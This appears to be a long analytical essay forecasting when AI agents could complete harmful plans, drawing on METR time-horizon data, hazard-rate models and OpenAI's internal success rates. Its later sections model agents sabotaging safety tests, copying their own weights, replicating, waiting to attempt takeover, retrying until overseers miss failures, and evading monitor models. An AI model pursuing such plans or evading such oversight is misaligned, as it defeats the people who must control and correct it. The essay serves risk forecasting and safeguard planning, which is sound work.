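METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude is about ten doublings, or three years at a 3.6-month doubling time. On one reading, this spread rules out a single date for a harmful plan. The software trend would give a date only for the plan's software stages, and a stage such as persuasion might have no meaningful horizon from which to calculate one.

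On the other reading, skills with shorter horizons only lag behind software. METR found similar exponential trends in the other domains. If horizons for every skill double every 3.6 months, a skill with a horizon one-fiftieth as long as software's would reach a given level about 20 months later.

The second reading depends on the growth rates actually being similar, and METR's range of 2.5 to 17 months is wide. At 17 months per doubling, closing a fiftyfold gap takes eight years. The gap also grows in the meantime. If one skill doubles every $D_1$ months and a slower one every $D_2$, the ratio between their horizons doubles every

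$$\frac{D_1 D_2}{D_2 - D_1}$$

months. For doubling times of 4 and 17 months that is 5.2 months, so a fiftyfold gap would become nearly 250-fold within a year.

*Think Fast* (2026) finds smaller differences in growth. It measures horizons when models have to answer without writing out their reasoning, so its levels can't be compared with METR's. Its doubling times range from 246 days for mathematics and science to 387 days for language and reasoning, though it describes these estimates as highly noisy. At those rates, the ratio between the two horizons would double about every 22 months, so adding a fixed delay would be a tolerable approximation for a year or two, but not for a decade. If Naam is right that AI performance on real research work is falling further behind the benchmarks, even this overstates how well the trend carries over.

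A forecaster can allow for different growth rates by dating each stage separately. If stage $i$ has length $L_i$, and the agent's horizon for that kind of work is $H_i$ and doubles every $D_i$ months, the last stage comes within reach after

$$W = \max_i \left( D_i \log_2 \frac{L_i}{H_i} \right)$$

months, leaving out any stage that the agent can avoid or hand over. A negative result means that every stage is already within reach. In the website example, with a two-hour stage, $W$ is just under five months if computer use doubles every 3.6 months and about 22 months if it doubles every 17. Even then the agent would have only a 50% chance at the last stage, so its chance of completing the whole plan would be lower.

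Treating the gap between software and other skills as a delay is reasonable for intrusion, where horizons have grown at least as fast as on software, and probably for computer use, which also has clear successes and failures to train on. This assumption is much harder to defend for persuasion and judgment about people, because no one has shown that an agent's success at either falls steadily as tasks take people longer. If a plan requires either skill, the software trend gives at best the earliest date at which agents could carry it out.

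## What success rate does a harmful plan need?

A harmful plan needs a high success rate if the agent gets only one attempt. If most failures go unnoticed, an agent that succeeds one time in ten could keep trying until it succeeds. This works only if its failures are partly due to bad luck, because retrying doesn't give the agent skills it lacks. The choice of success rate can move the forecast date by years. At a 3.6-month doubling time, agents would reach 99% reliability on a given plan roughly two to three years after they reached 50%.

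### How far apart are the 50% and 80% horizons?

METR puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes and its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. The 50% horizon is therefore at least five times as long, which is in line with METR's 2025 data, but the ratio varies between models. Zhao (2026) refitted METR's curves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, and the new slopes imply a ratio of four for Gemini 3 Pro and nearly ten for Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an 80% horizon takes a year to grow tenfold and reach the length of today's 50% horizon. Naam argues from OpenAI's records that the 80% horizon may be much shorter still on real work.

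Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people probably exaggerate the gap between 50% and 80% horizons. If METR rates a task at one hour when it takes people five, agents will fail it more often than true one-hour tasks. They then look less reliable at one hour than they are, and the fitted curve becomes too flat. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry expects this noise to make 80% horizons too short in general. He also found that leaving out the public tasks changes 80% horizons more than 50% horizons, and lowers them for most recent models.

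Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. His statistical model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length. Its chance can rise by at most 20 percentage points on easier tasks but fall by up to 80 on harder ones. Its average chance across all tasks of that length is therefore below 80%, and the average reaches 80% only on shorter tasks. He estimates the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 42.

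METR staff replied that their curve already reflects the hard tasks, because they fit it to every run on tasks of a given length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspects that Moss overestimates how much difficulty varies, because Moss's model includes tasks whose lengths researchers only guessed. Moss conceded that he had misdescribed METR's method but did not accept that it averages over tasks correctly.

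METR's reply seems stronger, since a curve fitted to all the runs at a given length does estimate the average success rate there. Still, the estimates for Opus 4.5 range from 5 to about 80 minutes, a gap of four doublings, or 14 months of progress. In Moss's forecasts, switching to the stricter definition delays an 80% horizon of one working month by 11 to 20 months, depending on the shape of the growth.

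### Why has no one measured a 99% horizon?

Marcus objects that a chart requiring only 50% success doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI. When commentators said that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart by solving nearly all its tasks, he replied that this was true only at the 50% success threshold. The same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%.

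He is right about most uses of AI at work. A company could not let an agent run its payroll if it failed half the time. But METR chose 50% because it is the easiest success rate to estimate, and higher rates are much harder to measure.

Kwa writes in his note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task length. If an agent completed all 300, one could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 1%. If each range covered one doubling of length, a suite running from one second to 30 hours would need 17 ranges and about 5,000 tasks, whereas TH1.1 has 228.

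The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them had broken scoring programs, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every agent's 99% horizon at zero. METR adds on its measurements page that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. It expects horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, but has not measured this.

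Anyone who wants a 99% horizon therefore has to extend a curve beyond the data that support it. The answer depends on the curve.

### The half-life model

The simplest candidate comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which here means the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. Ord assumed that an agent's hazard rate stays constant throughout a task, like the chance that a radioactive atom decays in the next minute. The 50% horizon $h$ is then the agent's half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

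$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of completing it. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task, because it has to succeed on both days.

Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability $q$ gives

$$t_q = h \log_2\frac{1}{q}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, and Ord considers the difference to be within the margin of error.

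A constant hazard rate would make sense if a long task were a chain of steps that must all succeed and agents recovered poorly from mistakes. Ord calculated that, with such a rate and a seven-month doubling time, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each further "nine" of reliability takes two more years. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, those delays shrink to 22 months and one year.

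A constant hazard rate did not fit the human results. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have had a 0.4% chance at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but more than 20% succeeded. (Ord gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, apparently because he halved the chance at each doubling of length rather than squaring it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but said the pattern could also come from averaging over people of different ability.

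### Do hazard rates fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard rate by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the rate to change as a task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When $k = 1$, this is Ord's half-life model. When $k$ is below 1, the hazard rate falls during the task, so an agent that has completed the early part is less likely to fail in the next hour. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model he tested. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but their $k$ was no closer to the human value.

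This result changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was convinced by the consistency of the result across models. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. If the hazard rate declines, agents should do better than his original model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

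Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one, and each fitted seven of the 14 models better. The two curves nearly agree for success rates between 20% and 80%, which provide most of the information, but diverge at the extremes. The table applies all three curves to an agent with a 40-hour horizon, using $k = 0.6$ for the Weibull curve and the earlier slope of 0.79 for the logistic.

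| Curve | 99% horizon | 90% horizon | 80% horizon | 10% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 35 minutes | 6.1 hours | 12.9 hours | 133 hours |
| Weibull | 2 minutes | 1.7 hours | 6.0 hours | 296 hours |
| METR's logistic | 7 minutes | 2.5 hours | 6.9 hours | 646 hours |

The 99% horizons from the Weibull and logistic curves differ by a factor of 17, or about 15 months of progress. This gap depends on the fitted slopes, and Ord reports a larger one, with the Weibull horizon a twentieth of the logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

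The disagreement about 10% horizons matters too, because some harmful plans might need no more than a 10% chance of success per attempt. According to the half-life model, the agent in the table has less than a 10% chance of completing a plan of one working month (167 hours). The logistic curve gives it a 10% chance of completing a plan nearly four times as long. TH1.1's tasks are too short to show which is right for the best agents.

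#### What repeated runs reveal

Zhao argues that a curve of success against task length can't show whether the hazard rate falls within a task, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant hazard rate within each task. Across the whole set, 28% of runs fail in the first hour, but only 7% of the runs that survive nine hours fail in the tenth, because almost all the runs that last that long are on the easier tasks.

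Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proves that it applies to METR's curve. When the logistic slope is below 1 and tasks differ enough in difficulty, tasks with constant, falling or rising hazard rates could all produce exactly the same curve, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them.

Running an agent twice on the same task can help show whether its hazard rate is constant. Two runs face twice the total hazard of one, so if the rate is constant, the chance that both succeed should equal the chance of completing a single task twice as long. If the rate rises during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is less than twice as long, because later hours add more hazard. It is more than twice as long if the rate falls. Zhao measures the gap between the two task lengths in doublings, so a value of one means a constant rate and a value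 below one means a rising rate. For example, the value is one if an agent completes half of its runs on four-hour tasks and succeeds in both of two runs on half of the two-hour tasks.

Zhao applied the test to METR's public records, which contain 41,629 runs for TH1.0 and 24,008 for TH1.1. A fault in the computing set-up could cause runs launched together to fail together, which would make the hazard rate appear to rise, so Zhao repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, with start times at least an hour apart.

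METR's data give no sign that hazard rates fall within a task, because no model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely above one in any of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence. For each of the five best models in TH1.0, the interval from separate batches lay entirely below one, which suggests a rising rate. GPT-5's ran from 0.12 to 0.54. The TH1.1 results are weaker. Only five of the ten best models had enough runs in separate batches, and three of those had intervals entirely below one. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten models had an interval entirely below one.

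A rising hazard rate could mean that errors build on one another, or that tasks' difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need to do them. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the same task at several lengths. The analysis also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which METR's data cannot confirm. Zhao reports personally checking the results after AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, so an independent check would be worthwhile.

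The curve gives an agent's chance of success at a new task from the same mix, whatever the cause of the curve's shape. But the cause matters if someone argues that an agent that has got through the first weeks of a harmful plan will probably finish it. That argument holds only if the hazard rate falls within the plan, and Zhao's results remove the main evidence that it does.

### What if the agent can try again?

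Marcus's objection assumes that a failure is costly. To see how much this matters, let $p$ be the chance that one attempt at a plan succeeds, and let $c$ be the chance that overseers catch a failed attempt and end the whole effort. The agent can succeed on its first attempt, or it can fail, escape notice and start again from the same position. Its chance of eventual success, $E$, therefore satisfies

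$$E = p + (1-p)(1-c)E$$

which gives

$$E = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)c}$$

An agent with a success rate of $p = 0.1$ per attempt, roughly the rate at which Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", has a 10% chance of eventual success if overseers catch every failure. That chance rises to 53% if they catch one failure in ten, and to 92% if they catch one in a hundred. In that last case, the agent would make about nine attempts on average. These illustrative figures assume that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success.

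The formula also gives the success rate that a forecaster should look up. For an even chance of eventual success, the agent needs

$$p = \frac{c}{1+c}$$

on each attempt. That is 50% if overseers catch every failure, 9% if they catch one in ten, and 1% if they catch one in a hundred. With a 40-hour horizon at 50%, the 9% horizon is 138 hours on the half-life model, 317 hours on the Weibull curve and 738 hours on METR's logistic. If overseers miss nine failures in ten, a plan would therefore come within reach 6 to 15 months earlier than the 50% horizon suggests.

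#### When failures repeat

The weakest assumption here is that attempts are independent. An agent that fails because it lacks a skill will keep failing, however many times it tries.

Suppose an agent's results on harmful plans split as GPT-5's did on tasks near its 50% horizon, so that it always succeeds at a third of the plans, always fails at another third and has an even chance on each attempt at the rest. On average, a single attempt succeeds half the time. Suppose also that the agent retries until it succeeds or is caught, and that overseers catch one failure in a hundred. If every attempt at any plan had an independent 50% chance, the agent would eventually succeed 99% of the time. With the split results, it would succeed only 66% of the time, because retrying doesn't help with the third of plans it cannot do.

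The effect is much larger for an agent with a low success rate. For example, an agent might always succeed at 5% of plans, succeed half the time at another 10%, and always fail at the other 85%. Its chance of success on a single attempt is 10%, as in the earlier example. If one failure in a hundred is caught, its chance of eventual success is about 15%, compared with 92% if attempts were independent.

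Nguyen and Fithian found that runs in METR's data were mostly unanimous, which suggests that real agents are closer to this pattern than to independence. Merlet Echavarría, whose results Zhao reports, estimated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. It was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Under METR's logistic curve, it would be about eight times shorter if runs were independent and tasks of the same length were equally hard.

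However, METR starts each run with the same instructions and no memory of earlier runs. An agent pursuing its own plan could remember what went wrong and try a different approach, so its second attempt might not fail for the same reason as the first. Its overseers could also learn from a failure they only partly noticed, which would raise $c$ for later attempts.

To change course, the agent must also realise that it has failed, and there is some evidence that agents are bad at this. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

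In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague where some code was. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to a different person and waited 81 turns for a reply. It never changed the account name back. An agent that made such a mistake during a harmful plan would fail to retry and would also leave evidence for an investigator.

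Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their results don't show how often agents notice and correct their errors. They also used an AI model to annotate the runs. Newer agents may well be better at recognizing failure, but the retry formula overestimates the success rate of any agent that cannot tell when it has failed.

### Which plans can survive a failure?

A single act of sabotage doesn't need a high success rate if a failed attempt looks like an honest mistake. Developers see faulty code and weak tests every day, so catching one doesn't necessarily stop the agent. An agent that managed to spoil one safety test in ten could keep trying on later assignments.

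Hiding a long campaign of sabotage is more demanding. If each of 200 acts has an independent 1% chance of revealing that the agent is acting deliberately, the agent has only a 13% chance of completing all 200 without revealing this. To have a 90% chance, it would need to hide its intent in each act 99.95% of the time. A forecaster may therefore need two success rates for the same campaign, a low one for doing damage and a very high one for staying hidden, and METR's suite can't measure the high one.

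For exfiltration, the success rate an agent needs depends on who holds the data. An agent willing to steal from any poorly defended company can try another after a failure, and because networks differ, it would be less likely to fail the same way again. An agent trying to copy its own weights usually has only its developer's network to attack. If the developer investigates every alarm, $c$ is close to 1 and the agent's overall chance of success is little more than its chance on the first attempt. But the agent needs to succeed only once, because the developer cannot take back a copy that has left its control.

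Rogue replication could tolerate the loss of many copies if the survivors replace them faster than people shut them down, so no single copy has to be highly reliable. The exception is a mistake that affects every copy at once, such as keeping all the money in one account that a bank can freeze. METR's view that replication needs much greater reliability against real opposition is most convincing for these shared points of failure.

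Takeover is the clearest case of a plan that allows only one attempt. An agent could restart preparations that failed unnoticed, but if an open attempt failed, people would probably shut down or retrain every copy they could find. An agent that expected to become more capable would therefore have a reason to wait until its chances were better. Marcus's objection is strongest here, because takeover is likely to succeed only if the agent can reliably get through the open stage.

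A risk forecast can use a much lower success rate. Most people would find a 10% chance of a successful takeover intolerable. On the three curves above, an agent's chance of completing a plan of fixed length passes 10% between 6 and 14 months before it passes 50%. Using the 50% horizon to decide when safeguards must be ready could therefore give a date that is too late.

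## How much shorter are horizons in messy and hostile conditions?

On real research work inside AI companies, agents' horizons appear to be roughly 20 to 40 times shorter than on benchmarks. Much of this gap may arise because the companies measure a task's length by how long it takes insiders, who work faster than METR's contractors. The gap at 50% success shows no clear sign of growing. No one has measured horizons under hostile conditions, where opponents respond and mistakes can expose the agent. These conditions probably matter most for rogue replication and takeover, and least for breaking into a network that nobody is watching.

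### What did METR find in 2025?

Messiness is METR's term for the features of real work that make it unlike a benchmark task. Its 2025 paper lists 16 of these features, including novelty, dependence on a limited resource, and an environment that changes while the agent works. The researchers scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task from 0 to 16 by counting how many of the features it had.

METR's tasks were fairly clean by this standard. Their average score was 3.2, and none scored above 8. METR rated writing a good research paper between 9 and 15.

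Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered agents' average success rate by about 8 percentage points. On the logistic curve used earlier, with a slope of 0.79, making a task 1.5 times as long also lowers success from 50% to 42%. Suppose a harmful plan scored 10 for messiness, nearly seven points above METR's average. If each point kept the same effect, the agent's horizon for that plan would be about one-sixteenth of its horizon on METR's suite, which would delay the forecast date by 14 months at a 3.6-month doubling time. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates beyond METR's messiest task and treats all 16 messiness factors as equally important.

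When METR split its tasks into a cleaner and a messier group, performance rose at similar rates in both, with no sign of a plateau in the messier one. This suggests that messiness does not slow growth, so a forecaster could treat it as a fixed delay. But METR designed these checks to detect large differences and could not rule out meaningfully slower growth on the work needed to automate software jobs.

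METR also repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. The horizon again grew exponentially, but with a shorter doubling time. METR suspected that the difference came from the benchmark's time estimates, which were meant to reflect how long a project's own maintainers would take. If those estimates understate a contractor's time most on easy tasks, older models' horizons come out too short and growth looks too fast.

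### How do agents do when people judge the work?

SWE-bench counts a code change as a success if it passes automatic tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a research note from March, which concluded that maintainers would reject many such changes. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a brief news summary, puts the rejected share at half and says the reasons were poor code quality and breaches of the projects' conventions.

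If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, an agent could never get more than 50% of its work accepted, even on very short tasks. It would get 40% accepted on tasks where its code passed the tests 80% of the time. Dividing METR's 50% horizon by some factor would therefore be the wrong correction. But the real rejection rate probably varies with task length, and newer models may write cleaner code.

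This matters more for harmful plans in which someone has to approve the agent's work. Sabotaged code usually has to get past a reviewer before it does any damage, so an agent whose honest work often fails review would have fewer chances to get sabotage accepted. It matters less for a program that copies model weights, which only has to run.

#### Judgment tasks

In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed no evaluation that METR staff found useful and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true only if METR's bar is easier to clear than designing an evaluation its staff would use.

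Pass-or-fail grading can also hide progress. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that people who ask a model for research ideas and reject everything below an acceptable standard may see no progress, even if each generation gets closer to it. Once models reach the standard, their success rate could rise quickly. A long run of failures on judgment tasks is therefore weak evidence that agents will keep failing for years, and it can't be used to estimate a growth rate. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

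Lee describes a deeper difficulty with real projects, where it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. These problems become more common as tasks grow from hours to weeks, and people already struggle to judge human workers in the same situations. Horizons could therefore grow rapidly on a suite of month-long tasks with clear scores while the horizon on less clearly defined work of the same length remained unknown.

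#### An open-ended project with a clear score

One METR experiment helps separate the effects of open-endedness from those of lacking a clear score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR gave six models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to make it faster.

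GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that each 1% takes a person about 16 hours, so these gains correspond to about 16 to 24 hours of human work. That is close to the horizons METR had measured on its own suite that spring, so this test shows no sign of a thirtyfold gap when the agent can measure its own progress.

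The comparison is loose because several small speedups could each be a separate short task. The same budget, spent on people at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour, would also have produced a speedup of about 4%. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be added to the project, though many were not very original.

### What do records from inside AI companies show?

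OpenAI's records cover far more varied work than any of these tests. For its September 2026 post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long each would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But OpenAI found that a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

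In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, because the intern works under human direction, while the 35% counts only tasks that agents completed on their own. An agent hiding a plan from its overseers would also have to work on its own, so the 35% figure is more relevant.

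In November, OpenAI published a post with success rates for some kinds of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the post, gives two more. The table combines the rates from both sources.

| Kind of work | Tasks completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
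| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run trained models | 25% |

These tasks probably differ in length, since checking on a training run may take less time than writing a piece of infrastructure. If they were equally long, the gap between 79% and 25% would correspond to a roughly twentyfold difference in horizon on METR's curve. The lowest rate is for writing software, the kind of work most similar to METR's suite, so unfamiliar subject matter cannot fully explain agents' poor results on real work.

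The spread is narrower across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. It also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal OpenAI poll would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. An agent that fails half the time is still very useful to someone who can spot and discard its failures, but an agent acting against its overseers would have to do that checking itself.

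### Are benchmark horizons thirty times too long?

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that these records show forecasts based on METR's chart to be badly wrong. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a similar chart, covering a single period, that the company published when it released Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026.

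He compares both with horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the index. His 33-fold gap for OpenAI therefore implies a benchmark horizon of about nine hours, and his 41-fold gap for Google implies one of about six hours.

Those inferred values are plausible. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, if the usual ratio between the two holds. If we instead use METR's published horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, the gaps would be about 12-fold for OpenAI and 21-fold for Google. Those figures are probably too low, because the companies were using newer models by autumn.

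Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the agents' tools. This makes sense when judging a model's ability, but an agent carrying out a harmful plan would also run into broken tools and dead ends. The adjustment doesn't seem to matter much, because the rough curve drawn earlier through OpenAI's unadjusted success rates also gives 16 minutes, although that curve extends well beyond the data.

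#### Which tasks do researchers hand over?

METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what its researchers delegate.

Changes in which tasks researchers give agents could make the agents' progress look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose that, among tasks of similar length, agents complete 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. If researchers give them equal numbers of each, the success rate is 50%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and give them three easy tasks for every hard one, the rate rises to 65% with no change in the agents. Now suppose the agents improve to 90% and 40%, and researchers respond by making four-fifths of the tasks hard. The success rate is again 50%, even though the agents are better at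 both kinds of task.

OpenAI's September post describes researchers handing over longer and more high-level work over time. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but tasks of the same length can still become harder. Growth at a fixed level of difficulty may therefore have been faster than the records suggest. If researchers mainly learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, growth was slower than they suggest.

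The September figures also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Tasks that are hard to judge are probably among the messiest, so the published rates could overstate how well agents do messy work.

#### Whose hours are they?

OpenAI's groups are based on estimates of how long a person would take. If that person is one of OpenAI's own researchers, the estimates would be much shorter than METR's for the same task, because METR's times come from newcomers. On METR's code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

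Applying that ratio to OpenAI's 16 minutes gives 1 hour 20 minutes to 4 hours 48 minutes on METR's scale. Naam's 33-fold gap shrinks to a factor between 1.8 and 6.6, and the 41-fold gap at Google shrinks to between 2.3 and 8.2. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the remaining delay is 3 to 11 months, compared with 18 or 19 months for the full gaps. Naam acknowledges that experts may be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors but says the gaps are larger than that. The difference in speed could explain most of the gaps, though he is right that it doesn't explain all of them.

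At 50% success, GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes estimated from OpenAI's October figures. The difference in speed between contractors and maintainers could explain that whole gap, since METR found that contractors took up to 18 times as long. METR's range comes from a handful of issues in a single code base, so the match may be a coincidence.

A forecaster therefore has to avoid correcting twice for the difference between insiders and newcomers. Suppose a harmful plan would take an insider eight hours. The forecaster can convert that to 40 to 144 newcomers' hours and compare it with METR's 40-hour horizon, which puts the plan between already within reach and 1.8 doublings away. Or the forecaster can compare the eight hours directly with OpenAI's horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, which also gives 1.8 doublings. Converting the plan to 144 hours and then comparing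 it with OpenAI's horizon would give six doublings, which overstates the wait by more than a year.

#### Is the gap widening?

Naam says the gap between forecasts and real work is growing every month. Google's single chart can't show this, so the table uses OpenAI's records instead. It compares the rough horizons from these records with the horizons of the best public model on METR's suite at about the same time.

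| | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on METR's suite | At least 16 h | About 40 h |
| 50% horizon on OpenAI's work | 50 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Gap at 50% | At least 19-fold | 18-fold |
| 80% horizon on METR's suite | 3 h 6 min | 7 to 10 h, inferred |
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's work | 13 min | 16 min |
| Gap at 80% | 14-fold | 26- to 38-fold |

The gap hardly changed at 50% success, and at 80% it roughly doubled or more, which supports Naam. But every 80% figure for OpenAI lies outside the range of its data, and the 80% horizon for GPT-6 Astra was inferred from its 50% horizon. METR also changed its task suite in between, and the spring values come from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that OpenAI's researchers may not have used.

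Different growth rates would eventually widen the gap at 50% too. If METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the horizon on OpenAI's work doubles every five months, the ratio between them doubles about every 13 months. Seven months of such rough data can't confirm or rule out a widening gap.

The gap between benchmark horizons and horizons on messy work would also widen if AI assistance mainly speeds up progress on problems that a computer can check. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which moved several forecasts to 2027, but Mother Jones notes that this finding came from scores on well-specified tests. A forecast that uses the faster growth rate should therefore not assume that the correction for messiness stays constant. Plans that need high reliability would be affected most, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has barely moved.

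### What changes when someone is trying to stop the agent?

OpenAI's researchers want their agents to succeed, so they explain unclear instructions and repair broken tools, and nobody changes a password to slow an agent down. Even the messiest work in these records therefore takes place in easier conditions than an agent would face in carrying out most harmful plans.

METR's suite is even more forgiving. Witkin quotes the 2025 paper's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones, including that all are scored automatically and very few penalize a single mistake. On such a task, an agent can type a wrong command, read the error message and try something else. The same command on a monitored network might set off an alarm, and getting caught once may end the plan.

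#### Opponents who respond

Defenders can also make the plan longer while the agent is working on it. Suppose a plan would take $L$ hours of skilled human work with no opposition. Every $T$ hours of real time, defenders change something, and each change costs the agent another $c$ hours of human-equivalent work. If the agent works $s$ times as fast as a person, the plan's total length becomes

$$L' = \frac{L}{1 - \frac{c}{sT}}$$

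If a plan takes 20 hours of work at human speed, and every ten hours defenders make a change that adds five hours of work, an agent working at human speed must do 40 hours of work to finish. An agent five times as fast must do only about 22, because defenders make fewer changes before it finishes. If the defenders also use AI and make such a change every hour, even the fast agent never finishes, because each change adds as much work as it can do in an hour.

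A time horizon deliberately leaves out speed, but speed helps decide who wins this kind of contest. The formula is a simplification, since real defenders don't respond at regular intervals and might not notice anything at all, but it shows that a plan has no fixed length once opponents respond. AISI's 20-hour estimate for "The Last Ones" applies to a network with no active defenders. The same attack could take far longer, or become impossible, if someone resisted it.

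#### Staying hidden from a monitor

METR has tested agents against one form of opposition, monitoring by another model. The agents tried to carry out a second task secretly while working on an ordinary one from HCAST, and the monitor reviewed their actions and flagged any agent that seemed to be doing something else. METR reports that how often the monitor caught them depended on the relative strength of the two models.

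This result complicates forecasts based on time horizons, because an agent's ability to evade a monitor depends only on the gap between their capabilities. An agent's horizon can double without making it any better at evading the monitor if the monitor improves as quickly. If a developer reserves its best model for monitoring, agents running on weaker models may never catch up. The danger is greatest when the newest model is the agent and an older one monitors it.

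In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR judged that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. Those models already had 50% horizons of at least 16 hours on METR's suite, so avoiding detection was probably a bigger obstacle for a closely watched agent than the length of the work. Stronger models have come out since, and the judgement applies only where a monitor is running.

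An agent also gets poor feedback on whether it has been detected. A failed program usually produces an error message, but a suspicious engineer may start an investigation without saying anything. This makes hiding harder to practise than programming, unless developers build training tasks with a monitor that scores the agent. Tests like METR's are very similar to such tasks, so reinforcement learning could teach the skill.

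#### Goals that are easy to check

Some harmful goals give an agent feedback as clear as a benchmark's. An agent can tell whether a password opens an account, and it can compare a copied file with the original. Security specialists use the same kind of feedback in capture-the-flag contests, where a competitor proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text.

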